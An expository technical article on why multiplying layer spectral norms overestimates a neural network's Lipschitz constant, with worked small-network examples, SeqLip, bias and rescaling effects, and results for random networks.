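# How loosely the product of layer spectral norms bounds a neural network's Lipschitz constant

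## Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and the product bound

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its Lipschitz constant measures its sensitivity as the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If a network has Lipschitz constant 5, its output changes by at most 5 units when its input changes by one unit.

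Scaman and Virmaux proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so most people use an upper bound instead. They multiply the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this product arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. It takes seconds to compute, but for most networks trained in the ordinary way it is far above the true value.

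The constant matters for robustness because, if it is small and the correct label leads the others by enough, no small change to the image can overturn that label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) built this idea into training in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The constant also matters for generalization, which is how well accuracy on the training examples carries over to new ones. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved an upper bound on the error on new examples that grows with the product of the layers' norms.

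### The network and its derivative

A feedforward network with $K$ layers alternates two operations. Layer $k$ multiplies its incoming vector by a weight matrix $W_k$ and adds a bias vector $b_k$. Between layers, every coordinate passes through an activation function $\rho$, most often the ReLU, $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Written out:

$$f(x)=W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K .$$

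Each coordinate that goes through an activation is a neuron.

The Lipschitz constant $L(f)$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs }x,y,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|W\|$, is the largest value of $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ over all nonzero vectors $v$. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions (its right singular vectors) that it sends to perpendicular output directions (its left singular vectors), stretching each by its own factor. Those factors are the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the spectral norm is $\sigma_1$.

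The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs at the point $x$. It describes what the network does to very small movements around $x$, and it gives a second way to write the constant:

$$L(f)=\sup_x\|J(x)\|.$$

The network's Lipschitz constant is the supremum of $\|J\|$, the spectral norm of its Jacobian, over all inputs where the Jacobian exists. Along the straight line from $x$ to $y$, each tiny step moves the output at most $\|J\|$ times as far as the input, so the distance between the outputs is at most the largest $\|J\|$ on the line times the distance between $x$ and $y$. Conversely, a small enough step from any point, in the direction its Jacobian stretches most, achieves a ratio as close to $\|J\|$ as one likes. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so the Jacobian does not exist at some inputs. By Rademacher's theorem, which Scaman and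 Virmaux use here, those inputs have zero volume and we can leave them out of the supremum.

For a feedforward network the chain rule gives the Jacobian explicitly:

$$J(x)=W_K\,D_{K-1}(x)\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

Each $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with one gate per neuron, equal to the derivative of the neuron's activation at the input $x$. For a ReLU, the gate is 1 if the neuron receives a positive number and 0 if it receives a negative one. For tanh, it lies between 0 and 1. The weight matrices are fixed, so only the gates change with $x$. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear (strictly, linear plus a constant on each piece), and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of any piece's linear part.

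### Deriving the bound

The derivation has two steps. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ and $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$. Applying the definition twice,

$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(y))\|\le L_g\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le L_gL_h\|x-y\|,$$

so constants multiply when functions follow one another. The result is only an upper limit. The pair of points that $h$ pulls apart most need not land where $g$ is steepest.

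The other step is to find the constant of a single layer. For $x\mapsto Wx+b$ the bias cancels in the subtraction and leaves $\|W(x-y)\|\le\|W\|\,\|x-y\|$, with equality when $x-y$ points along the leading right singular vector. A linear layer's constant is therefore exactly its spectral norm. The ReLU never pushes two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. Together:

$$L(f)\le\|W_K\|\,\|W_{K-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\| .$$

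The Jacobian formula gives the same bound, because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and no gate matrix has a norm above 1.

Scaman and Virmaux trace the bound to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples, which are barely visible changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer norms of AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers. The norms ranged from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

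### Layers that are not plain matrices

Other parts of a real network each need their own factor in the product. A residual block, for example, computes $x+g(x)$. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives the block the factor $1+L(g)$.

Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, has Lipschitz constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. Several papers, including one by Szegedy and colleagues, give this constant without stating the condition. Bartlett and colleagues show that when one input can appear in $m$ windows, the Euclidean factor is $\sqrt m$, which is 3 for three-by-three windows that move one pixel at a time.

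After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of those numbers in absolute value. Tsuzuku and colleagues merge it with the neighbouring convolution and take the norm of the combined map, which can only lower the bound. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) says that people rarely count batch normalization. If they leave it out when this constant exceeds 1, the product may no longer be an upper bound.

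Activation functions can also contribute a factor to the bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid (earlier papers used 1, which is valid but looser than necessary) and about 1.13 for GELU. Twelve layers of GELU would raise the bound by a factor of 4.3. The product bound cannot be applied to dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, because its sensitivity grows without limit as its inputs grow and it therefore has no global Lipschitz constant.

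### Power iteration, and why the bound is cheap

A full singular value decomposition of a large matrix is slow, and the bound needs only $\sigma_1$. Power iteration finds it with nothing but multiplications:

1. Start from a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Replace $v$ by $W^{\top}Wv$ and rescale it to length 1.
3. Repeat step 2 as often as time allows, then report $\|Wv\|$.

The starting vector is a linear combination of the right singular vectors, and each round multiplies the $i$-th component by $\sigma_i^2$. The other components therefore shrink relative to the leading one by a factor of at least $(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2$ per round, so convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, because any unit vector $v$ that does not maximize $\|Wv\|$ gives a smaller value, so the estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound on the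 spectral norm.

Delattre and colleagues tested power iteration on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. On average, ten rounds underestimated the largest singular value by 3.3%, 100 rounds by 0.14%, and 1,000 rounds by about 0.0002%. The 1,000 rounds took a tenth of a second, compared with a second and a half for the full decomposition. Their own method, Gram iteration, overestimates the value instead. It repeatedly replaces the matrix $G$ with $G^{\top}G$, which squares every singular value. It then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and a further root to undo the repeated squaring. The sum includes all the singular values, so the estimate can never fall below the largest. After ten rounds, it was less than 0.001% too high.

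Power iteration can estimate the spectral norm of a convolutional layer without building the layer's matrix. A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. This is a linear operation, so it has a matrix, but the matrix is enormous. For a layer that takes 64 channels of 56 by 56 pixels to 64 channels of the same size, it has some 40 billion entries, each either zero or a copy of one of the 36,864 numbers in a three-by-three kernel. Gouk and colleagues point out that multiplying by $W$ is the layer's ordinary forward pass, and multiplying by $W^{\top}$ is the backward pass that training software already provides. Each round of power iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, on a single vector rather than a batch of images, and automatically accounts for padding and stride. Scaman and Virmaux compute the same product, $W^{\top}Wx$, as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$,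 where $f$ is the layer.

Some earlier methods flattened a convolution's kernel into a small matrix and used that matrix's norm as the layer's norm, which gives the wrong value. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms on randomly chosen single filters and found them very different every time. For example, a three-by-three kernel of ones flattens to a row of nine ones with norm 3, but if the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution multiplies a uniformly grey image by 9. Wrapping also makes the correct norm easier to compute, because the Fourier transform then splits the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest of those matrices' norms.

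Delattre and colleagues report running times for whole networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. With 100 rounds of power iteration per convolution, the calculation took 0.64 seconds on one graphics card for the 16-layer VGG16 and 3.0 seconds for the 152-layer ResNet152. It uses only the weights, not the images, and treats each layer separately, so running time grows roughly with depth. Errors in the individual norms multiply across layers, however. One very fast approximation in their comparison overestimated the norms of single convolutions in an 18-layer ResNet by factors of 1.4 to 7.7, and the resulting bound for the network was 30 billion times the carefully computed product. This excess is in addition to any overestimate in the exact product.

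### A product that is exact, and four numbers to keep apart

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases, and let

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the product bound is 6. The function is $f(x_1,x_2)=(6\max(0,x_1),\ \max(0,x_2))$. It sends $(0,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(6,0)$, increasing the distance between them from 1 to 6. This pair attains the bound, so the Lipschitz constant is 6. The slack factor, meaning the product bound divided by the true constant, is 1. The bound is attained because $W_1$ and $W_2$ stretch the same direction most, and the ReLU between them leaves that direction unchanged when $x_1$ is positive. Swapping the 2 and the 1 in $W_2$ keeps both norms the same but lowers the constant to 3, which raises the slack factor to 2.

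The original version of this network also separates four quantities that discussions of Lipschitz constants often run together. The global constant is 6. A local constant confines the inputs to a stated region: within distance 1 of the point $(-5,2)$ the first gate is always closed, the Jacobian has a single nonzero entry equal to 1, and the local constant is 1. A sampled lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm among the inputs somebody happened to try. It is 6 if any of them has a positive first coordinate and at most 1 if they all have a negative one. The product bound is 6 whatever the inputs. Provided the samples come from inside the region, the order is always

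$$\text{sampled lower bound}\le\text{local constant}\le\text{global constant}\le\text{product bound}.$$

Guaranteeing a limit on a network's sensitivity requires an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Sampling gives only a lower bound, and the average Jacobian norm over a dataset, which some papers report, is an even weaker one. Sampling does not necessarily save computation either. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimate that evaluating the Jacobian of a 50-layer ResNet at every ImageNet training image would take almost as much computation as training the network.

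Khromov and Singh also give an example small enough to estimate most of the quantities in the chain. They trained a ReLU classifier to separate three classes of points in a 10 × 10 square. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8. Evaluating the norm at a million points spread densely over the whole square raised the maximum only to 144.2, which is a good lower estimate of the local constant on the square. The training points gave nearly as large a value because the function changes fastest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries. The product bound was 389.1, about 2.7 times the estimate for the square. The global constant, which also covers inputs outside the square, lies between 144.2 and 389.1.

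## Why multiplying layer norms overestimates

The product bound multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, but these worst cases need not happen together. A very small step away from an input grows by the full product only if every matrix stretches it as much as possible and no gate shortens it.

Let $v_k$ be the leading right singular vector of $W_k$ and $u_k$ the leading left one, so that $W_kv_k=\|W_k\|u_k$. A step along $v_1$ leaves the first matrix along $u_1$, and the second matrix stretches it fully only if it arrives along $v_2$. Scaman and Virmaux give this as the condition for equality: at every hidden layer, the gates must map $u_k$ to $v_{k+1}$. Gates are poor at turning vectors, though. Each gate multiplies one coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, so a vector keeps its whole length only if the gate is 1 wherever the vector has a nonzero coordinate, and in that case the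 vector does not turn at all. The product bound is therefore exact when two things are true:

- For every hidden layer $k$, $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ lie along the same line.
- Some input opens, in all layers at once, every gate where these vectors have a nonzero coordinate.

If a matrix's largest singular value is repeated, any direction in the span of the corresponding singular vectors works. For smooth activation functions, the gates only need to approach 1 along some sequence of inputs.

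### Misaligned singular vectors

Network A has two neurons in each layer and no biases, and it alternates two weight matrices:

$$W_1=W_3=\dots=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=W_4=\dots=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every layer has norm 10, so each pair of layers contributes 100 to the product. But the first matrix in a pair stretches only the first coordinate, and the second matrix stretches only the second. The pair therefore multiplies a positive number in either coordinate by 10, and its true Lipschitz constant is 10. With $p$ pairs, the bound is $100^p$ and the true constant is $10^p$, so the slack factor is $10^p$. For ten layers, the Lipschitz constant is 100,000 and the product bound is ten billion.

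The ReLUs have nothing to do with this, since the numbers would be the same without them. For two matrices with nothing in between, the singular value decomposition $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^{\top}$ shows where the loss occurs:

$$\|W_2W_1\|=\|\Sigma_2\,(V_2^{\top}U_1)\,\Sigma_1\|.$$

The outer factors $U_2$ and $V_1^{\top}$ only rotate or reflect, so they don't affect the norm. The entries of $V_2^{\top}U_1$ are the cosines of the angles between the directions that $W_1$ produces and the directions that $W_2$ stretches. If two 2×2 matrices each have singular values 10 and 1, and their leading directions coincide, the norm of their product is 100. At an angle of 45 degrees the norm is 71.4, at 80 degrees it is 21.8, and at a right angle it is 10, as in network A. So a moderate angle reduces the norm only a little. In many dimensions, however, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.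 With 1,000 neurons, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.03.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this for networks without activation functions. It considers square matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ that multiply to the identity, so the network returns its input and has Lipschitz constant 1. The product bound is then 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally, meaning that its condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) is 1. This is because the other layers together have to undo whatever one layer does. If $W_K$ has condition number 10, the product of the norms is at least $\|W_K\|\,\|W_K^{-1}\|=10$. A pair from network A, divided by 10, is an example of this case.

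### What the gates can realign

Network B has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Its input weights are $(1,-1)$ and its output weights are $(1,1)$, so it computes

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|.$$

Both weight vectors have length $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2, but the slope is never steeper than 1. The leading directions, $u_1=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, are orthogonal, so without the ReLUs the two neurons would cancel and the output would always be zero. With the ReLUs, one neuron outputs zero at any nonzero $x$. Setting that neuron's entry in $u_1$ to zero leaves a vector whose inner product with $v_2$ is $\pm\tfrac12$, so the slope is $\pm1$, half the product bound in magnitude.

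So closing a gate can make a network more sensitive, which is easy to miss if one thinks of gates only as things that shorten vectors. Rotating the hidden axes of a single pair from network A by 45 degrees gives a larger example:

$$W_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}10&-1\\10&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-10&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

When both gates are open, the Jacobian is still the product of the two matrices, which is 10 times the identity. When only one gate is open, the Jacobian has norm 50.5. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 50.5, while the product bound is 100. The ReLU makes the pair of layers about five times as sensitive as they would be without it.

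With one hidden layer, no other weights compute $|x|$ with a smaller product. Let neuron $i$ have input weight $w_i$ and output weight $a_i$. When $x$ is large and positive, only neurons with positive $w_i$ respond to changes in $x$, so their products $w_ia_i$ must add up to 1. When $x$ is large and negative, only neurons with negative $w_i$ respond, so their products must add up to −1. The absolute values $|w_ia_i|$ therefore sum to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two norms is at least that sum.

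The limitation goes back to Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, reports their result as saying that no ReLU network can learn $|x|$ if its layerwise bound is below 2. For spectral norms and deeper networks, that figure is a little too high. Take

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_3=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

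with ReLUs between them and no biases. This network also computes $|x|$, and its norms $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt5/4$ multiply to about 1.77. (The floor of 2 does hold at every depth if one measures distances by the largest coordinate, where a matrix's norm is its largest absolute row sum.)

For some nonlinear functions, however, extra layers cannot bring the product all the way down to 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a network is linear if every layer has spectral norm at most 1, the activations are monotonic, 1-Lipschitz and act on one neuron at a time, and the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU layer preserves the gradient's length only where every neuron that affects the output is active, and a network whose relevant neurons are always active is linear. The theorem does not apply to nonlinear functions such as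 $\max(0,x)$, which has slope 1 on only half of the line and which a single neuron computes with a product bound of exactly 1. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) extends the negative results to weight constraints in any $p$-norm.

Ordinary training does not find the weights with the smallest product of norms either. Splittgerber trained 20 small ReLU networks on samples of $|x|$ without constraining their norms, and computed their Lipschitz constants exactly. The true constant averaged 1.15, while the product bound averaged 3.12.

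### SeqLip: a factor for each activation layer

Scaman and Virmaux turned the partial realignment into a tighter upper bound, which they call SeqLip because it applies to sequential networks. It starts from the Jacobian formula and discards the question of which gates an input can actually open. Every gate may take any value between 0 and 1:

$$L(f)\le\max_{D_1,\dots,D_{K-1}}\|W_K\,D_{K-1}\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1\|,$$

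where the maximum runs over all diagonal matrices with entries in $[0,1]$. Settings of 0 and 1 are enough, but there are $2^n$ of them for $n$ hidden neurons, so a direct search is hopeless for all but tiny networks. SeqLip breaks the search into one piece per activation layer:

1. Write each weight matrix as $U_k\Sigma_kV_k^{\top}$ and drop the outermost factors $U_K$ and $V_1^{\top}$, which do not change the norm.
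2. Split the singular values of every inner layer into two square roots, $\Sigma_k=\Sigma_k^{1/2}\Sigma_k^{1/2}$, and assign one to the gates before the layer and the other to the gates after it.
3. Bound the norm of the whole product by the product of the pieces' norms, and maximize over each set of gates separately.

The result is

$$\hat L_{\text{SeqLip}}=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\ \max_{D_k}\ \big\|\tilde\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^{\top}\,D_k\,U_k\tilde\Sigma_k\big\|,$$

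where $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is $\Sigma_k$ for the first and last layers and $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$ for the others. If one bounded each piece by the norms of its own factors, the square roots would recombine into the ordinary product bound, so SeqLip is never larger than that bound.

With one hidden layer there is only one piece, and SeqLip is exact whenever some input produces the gate setting that attains the maximum. It gives 1 for network B. For network A with four layers, the pieces are 10, $\sqrt{10}$ and 10, and their product is about 316, compared with a true constant of 100 and a product bound of 10,000. SeqLip exceeds network A's true constant by the same factor of $\sqrt{10}$ at every depth from four layers on.

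For layers of up to about 20 neurons, Scaman and Virmaux try every gate setting. For wider layers, they use gradient ascent to search for the maximum and, if the layer is very large, keep only its 200 leading singular vectors. Gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound, although it was within 1% of the exact value wherever they could check. On the small networks they trained, SeqLip lowered the product bound by a factor of at most about 8.

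How much SeqLip gains depends on two quantities. One is the best overlap that gates can produce between neighbouring leading directions,

$$c_k=\max_{D}|\langle D\,v_{k+1},u_k\rangle|.$$

The other is the ratio $r_k$ of a layer's second singular value to its first. Scaman and Virmaux's theorem reads

$$\hat L_{\text{SeqLip}}\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|\ \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\sqrt{(1-r_k-r_{k+1})\,c_k^2+r_k+r_{k+1}+r_kr_{k+1}}\,,$$

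which is informative only when neighbouring ratios add up to less than 1. If the ratios are negligible, each activation layer multiplies the bound by $c_k$. A sizeable second singular value weakens the guarantee, because a step that misses the leading direction can still grow along the next one.

For random directions, $c_k$ has a simple limit. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent random unit vectors with $n$ coordinates. Their inner product is the sum of the terms $u_iv_i$, about half of which are positive and half negative, so it nearly cancels. Gates can prevent the cancellation by closing every neuron whose term is negative, and no other setting gives a larger positive sum. What remains is the sum of the positive terms. For large $n$ each coordinate behaves like a standard normal variable divided by $\sqrt n$, so with $U$ and $V$ independent standard normal variables the sum approaches

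$$\mathbb E[\max(0,UV)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|U|\;\mathbb E|V|=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi}=\tfrac1\pi\approx0.318 .$$

The best possible gates therefore raise the overlap from nearly zero to almost a third. Over $K-1$ activation layers, SeqLip is smaller than the product bound by a factor of about $\pi^{K-1}$, which is 97 for $K=5$ and nearly 30,000 for $K=10$. The true constant is no larger than SeqLip, so the product overestimates it by at least this factor.

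That conclusion requires wide layers, leading directions that are independent from one layer to the next, and second singular values far below the first. Scaman and Virmaux built networks of this kind from random orthogonal matrices with 100 neurons per layer, and SeqLip followed the predicted decline closely when the ratio of singular values was small. The ratio must be very small for the theorem to guarantee a factor near 0.32 per activation layer. If $r_k=0.1$ in every layer, the guaranteed factor is only 0.54, and above about 0.41 the theorem guarantees no improvement. Training also makes neighbouring layers dependent, so their leading directions are not independent. Scaman and Virmaux describe $\pi^{K-1}$ as the best improvement one can hope for, but the slack itself can be larger. Replacing the 10s in network A with a large enough number makes the slack as large as one likes.

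### Biases decide which gates open together

Biases do not appear anywhere in the product bound or in SeqLip. Network C shows what this omission can cost. It has input weights $(1,-1)$, output weights $(1,-1)$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ on its two hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x+b_1)-\max(0,\,-x+b_2).$$

The leading directions are identical this time, and the product bound is again 2. With both biases at zero, one neuron becomes active exactly where the other becomes inactive, so $f(x)=x$ and the Lipschitz constant is 1. With both biases at 5, both neurons are active for $x$ between −5 and 5, where $f(x)=2x$. The Lipschitz constant is then 2, so the product bound is exact. The weights are the same in both cases, so no valid bound computed from the weights alone can be less than 2 for either.

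Kuang and colleagues show that the effect grows with width. One of their constructions has $d$ hidden ReLU neurons, all with input weight 1, and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. For $d=100$ the product bound is $\sqrt{100}\cdot\sqrt{100}=100$ whatever the biases are, but the true constant depends on them. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the output is constant, so the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the 50 neurons with output weight −1 are active for inputs between −1 and 1. The slope there is −50, so the true constant is 50.

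Smooth activations behave the same way. Kuang and colleagues pair up tanh neurons with opposite output weights and shift one neuron in each pair. With 50 pairs, the product bound is 100, while the true constant is 0 without the shift and at least 29 when the shift is 1. With sine activations, changing only the biases can reduce the constant from the full product bound to zero. Kuang and colleagues compare this to wave interference, because the biases determine whether the neurons are steepest at the same place, so that their slopes add up, or whether opposite slopes cancel. They point out that the tighter bounds from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, also ignore biases and so can be infinitely loose too.

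Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound is exact for two kinds of network with a single square weight matrix. In the first, biases and an activation follow the matrix, and the result holds for all but exceptional matrices. In the second, an activation precedes the matrix, with or without biases. In both cases, one can solve for an input that puts every neuron at its steepest point at once. When the activation has a matrix on both sides, there may be no such input, or the neurons' contributions may cancel afterwards.

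### Dead neurons

A dead neuron is one whose gate is closed for every input. It contributes nothing to the function, but its weights still count towards the norms. Kuang and colleagues give the example

$$y=\max(0,\,1000x),\qquad z=\max(0,\,-1000y).$$

The product bound from $x$ to $z$ is a million, but the true constant is 0. Since $y$ is never negative, $-1000y$ is never positive, so the ReLU always sets $z$ to 0. Each layer has only one neuron, so no directions can be misaligned, and the whole overestimate comes from this inactive ReLU.

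Looking at a neuron's own weights is not enough to tell whether it is dead. In another construction from the same paper, a neuron receives the value $z$ of an earlier neuron and passes on

$$\alpha\,\max\!\big(0,\ b-a-\max(0,\,z-a)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ equal to a million, say. This expression has slope $-\alpha$ when $z$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and slope 0 everywhere else. If the earlier layers never produce a value inside that window, the factor of a million has no effect. If a tiny set of inputs does produce one, the network can be a million times steeper there. To know which is the case, one has to work out what values the earlier layers can reach, and in general that is a hard computational problem.

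### Diagonal rescaling

The product bound can also differ between networks that compute the same function. A ReLU satisfies $\max(0,ct)=c\max(0,t)$ for every positive $c$, so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the function. But this diagonal rescaling does change the norms. The earlier network, with weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, has a product bound of 6, which is exact. Rescaling its second neuron by $c=100$ turns the matrices into $\mathrm{diag}(3,100)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,0.01)$, with norms 100 and 2, which raises the bound to 200. Kuang and colleagues state more generally that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large product bound.

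The same freedom can reduce the bound. In each pair of network A, divide the first hidden neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10. The matrices become the identity and $\mathrm{diag}(10,10)$, their norms multiply to 10, and the slack is gone at every depth. Network B does not respond to this treatment. If one multiplies the incoming weights of its two neurons by $s$ and $t$, the product becomes

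$$\sqrt{s^2+t^2}\,\sqrt{\frac1{s^2}+\frac1{t^2}}=\sqrt{2+\frac{s^2}{t^2}+\frac{t^2}{s^2}}\,,$$

which is smallest when $s=t$, and then it is 2, as before. The formula is the same for network C. Rescaling repairs network A because its mismatch runs along the axes of individual neurons. For the pair rotated by 45 degrees, no rescaling gets below 100.

Minimizing over all rescalings gives the bound

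$$L(f)\le\min_{\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_{K-1}}\|W_K\Lambda_{K-1}\|\ \|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1}W_{K-1}\Lambda_{K-2}\|\cdots\|\Lambda_1^{-1}W_1\|,$$

where each $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries (if no minimum exists, one takes the limit). It is valid for tanh and other activations with slopes between 0 and 1 as well, even though rescaling a tanh neuron would change the function. Diagonal matrices commute, so $\Lambda_k^{-1}D_k\Lambda_k=D_k$, and one can insert the scalings into the Jacobian formula without altering the Jacobian.

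Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained to recognize MNIST handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. A standard optimizer searching over rescalings lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and a method based on semidefinite programming reached 17.88 in almost five minutes. Rescaling alone gave slightly more than half of the improvement. They add that for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the two methods give nearly the same result. These results cover only one small architecture on an easy task, but they suggest that some of the slack in trained networks comes from how training happened to distribute the weights, and that removing it takes little computation.

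### How slack compounds with depth

Cut a network into two blocks, so that $f=g\circ h$, and write $P$ for the product bound of each part. The norms multiply exactly, $P(f)=P(g)\,P(h)$, but the true constants only satisfy $L(f)\le L(g)\,L(h)$. Dividing one by the other,

$$\frac{P(f)}{L(f)}\ \ge\ \frac{P(g)}{L(g)}\cdot\frac{P(h)}{L(h)} .$$

The slack factor of the whole network is at least the product of the slack factors of its blocks. If the bound on every block is too large by some fixed factor above 1, the total overestimate grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

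A chain of 20 copies of network B still computes $|x|$, because taking the absolute value repeatedly is the same as taking it once. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, but its product bound is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Twenty copies of network C with zero biases compute $x$, with the same constant and the same bound. But if every hidden bias in the C chain is 5, all the gates are open for inputs near zero, each copy doubles the slope there, and the true constant equals the bound. The two C chains have identical weights, so the biases alone change the slack factor from about a million to 1.

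The inequality sets only a minimum, because combining blocks can add slack even when each block has little. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) fitted a square wave with networks of eight hidden layers. In a network with orthogonal weight matrices, whose norms are all 1, they found inputs at which each layer reached at least 99% of its own bound. The steepest point they found for the whole network reached only 74% of the product, although their search may have missed a steeper one. Their own design coordinates the weights of neighbouring layers, so that individual norms can exceed 1 while the whole network's Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most 1. The product of that network's layer norms was 65.9, so its slack factor was at least 65.9.

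## How large the gap is in random and trained networks

Measuring a slack factor requires the true Lipschitz constant, which is infeasible to compute for most networks. But in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025, revised in October 2026), Dirksen, Finke and colleagues determined the constant up to a fixed factor for wide ReLU networks with random weights, as networks have when training begins. For trained networks, researchers have measured the product bound, which is an upper bound on the true constant, and sampled Jacobian norms, which give a lower bound.

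### Random networks

The networks in the theorem have $d$ inputs, $H$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons each, and a single output. All weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/N}$, except in the last layer, where it is 1. This is a variant of He initialization, a common way of choosing a ReLU network's starting weights. If all biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, then with high probability

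$$c\,\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}\ \le\ L(f)\ \le\ C\,\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are fixed numbers that depend on neither the width, the depth nor the number of inputs. Since $\ln(eH)=1+\ln H$, the true constant barely grows with depth, and it does not grow with width at all.

The product bound for the same networks follows from a standard fact about random matrices. If a large matrix has $m$ rows, $n$ columns and independent normal entries with standard deviation $s$, its spectral norm is close to $s(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$. The first layer therefore has norm $\sqrt2\,(1+\sqrt{d/N})$, each of the $H-1$ square layers has norm $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and the last layer, a single row of $N$ standard normal numbers, has norm $\sqrt N$. Together:

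$$\text{product bound}\ \approx\ \sqrt2\,\Big(1+\sqrt{d/N}\Big)\,(2\sqrt2)^{H-1}\,\sqrt N .$$

With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons per layer and ten hidden layers, the product is $1.86\times11{,}585\times31.6$, or about 680,000, while the formula for the true constant gives about 18. With 20 hidden layers, the product would be 32,768 times larger, but the formula would give 20.

These numbers are only an illustration. The fixed factors $c$ and $C$ are unknown, and the theorem requires $N$ to be at least some constant times $dH^6\ln(eH)$, which in this example is 330 million neurons per layer even if that constant is 1. The upper half of the theorem, which proves the product loose, requires less width, but still about 11 million neurons per layer. Greater width also makes the product a looser bound, because the product grows with $\sqrt N$ and the true constant does not. At 11 million neurons per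 layer, the ratio between the two formulas rises from about 37,500 to about 3 million.

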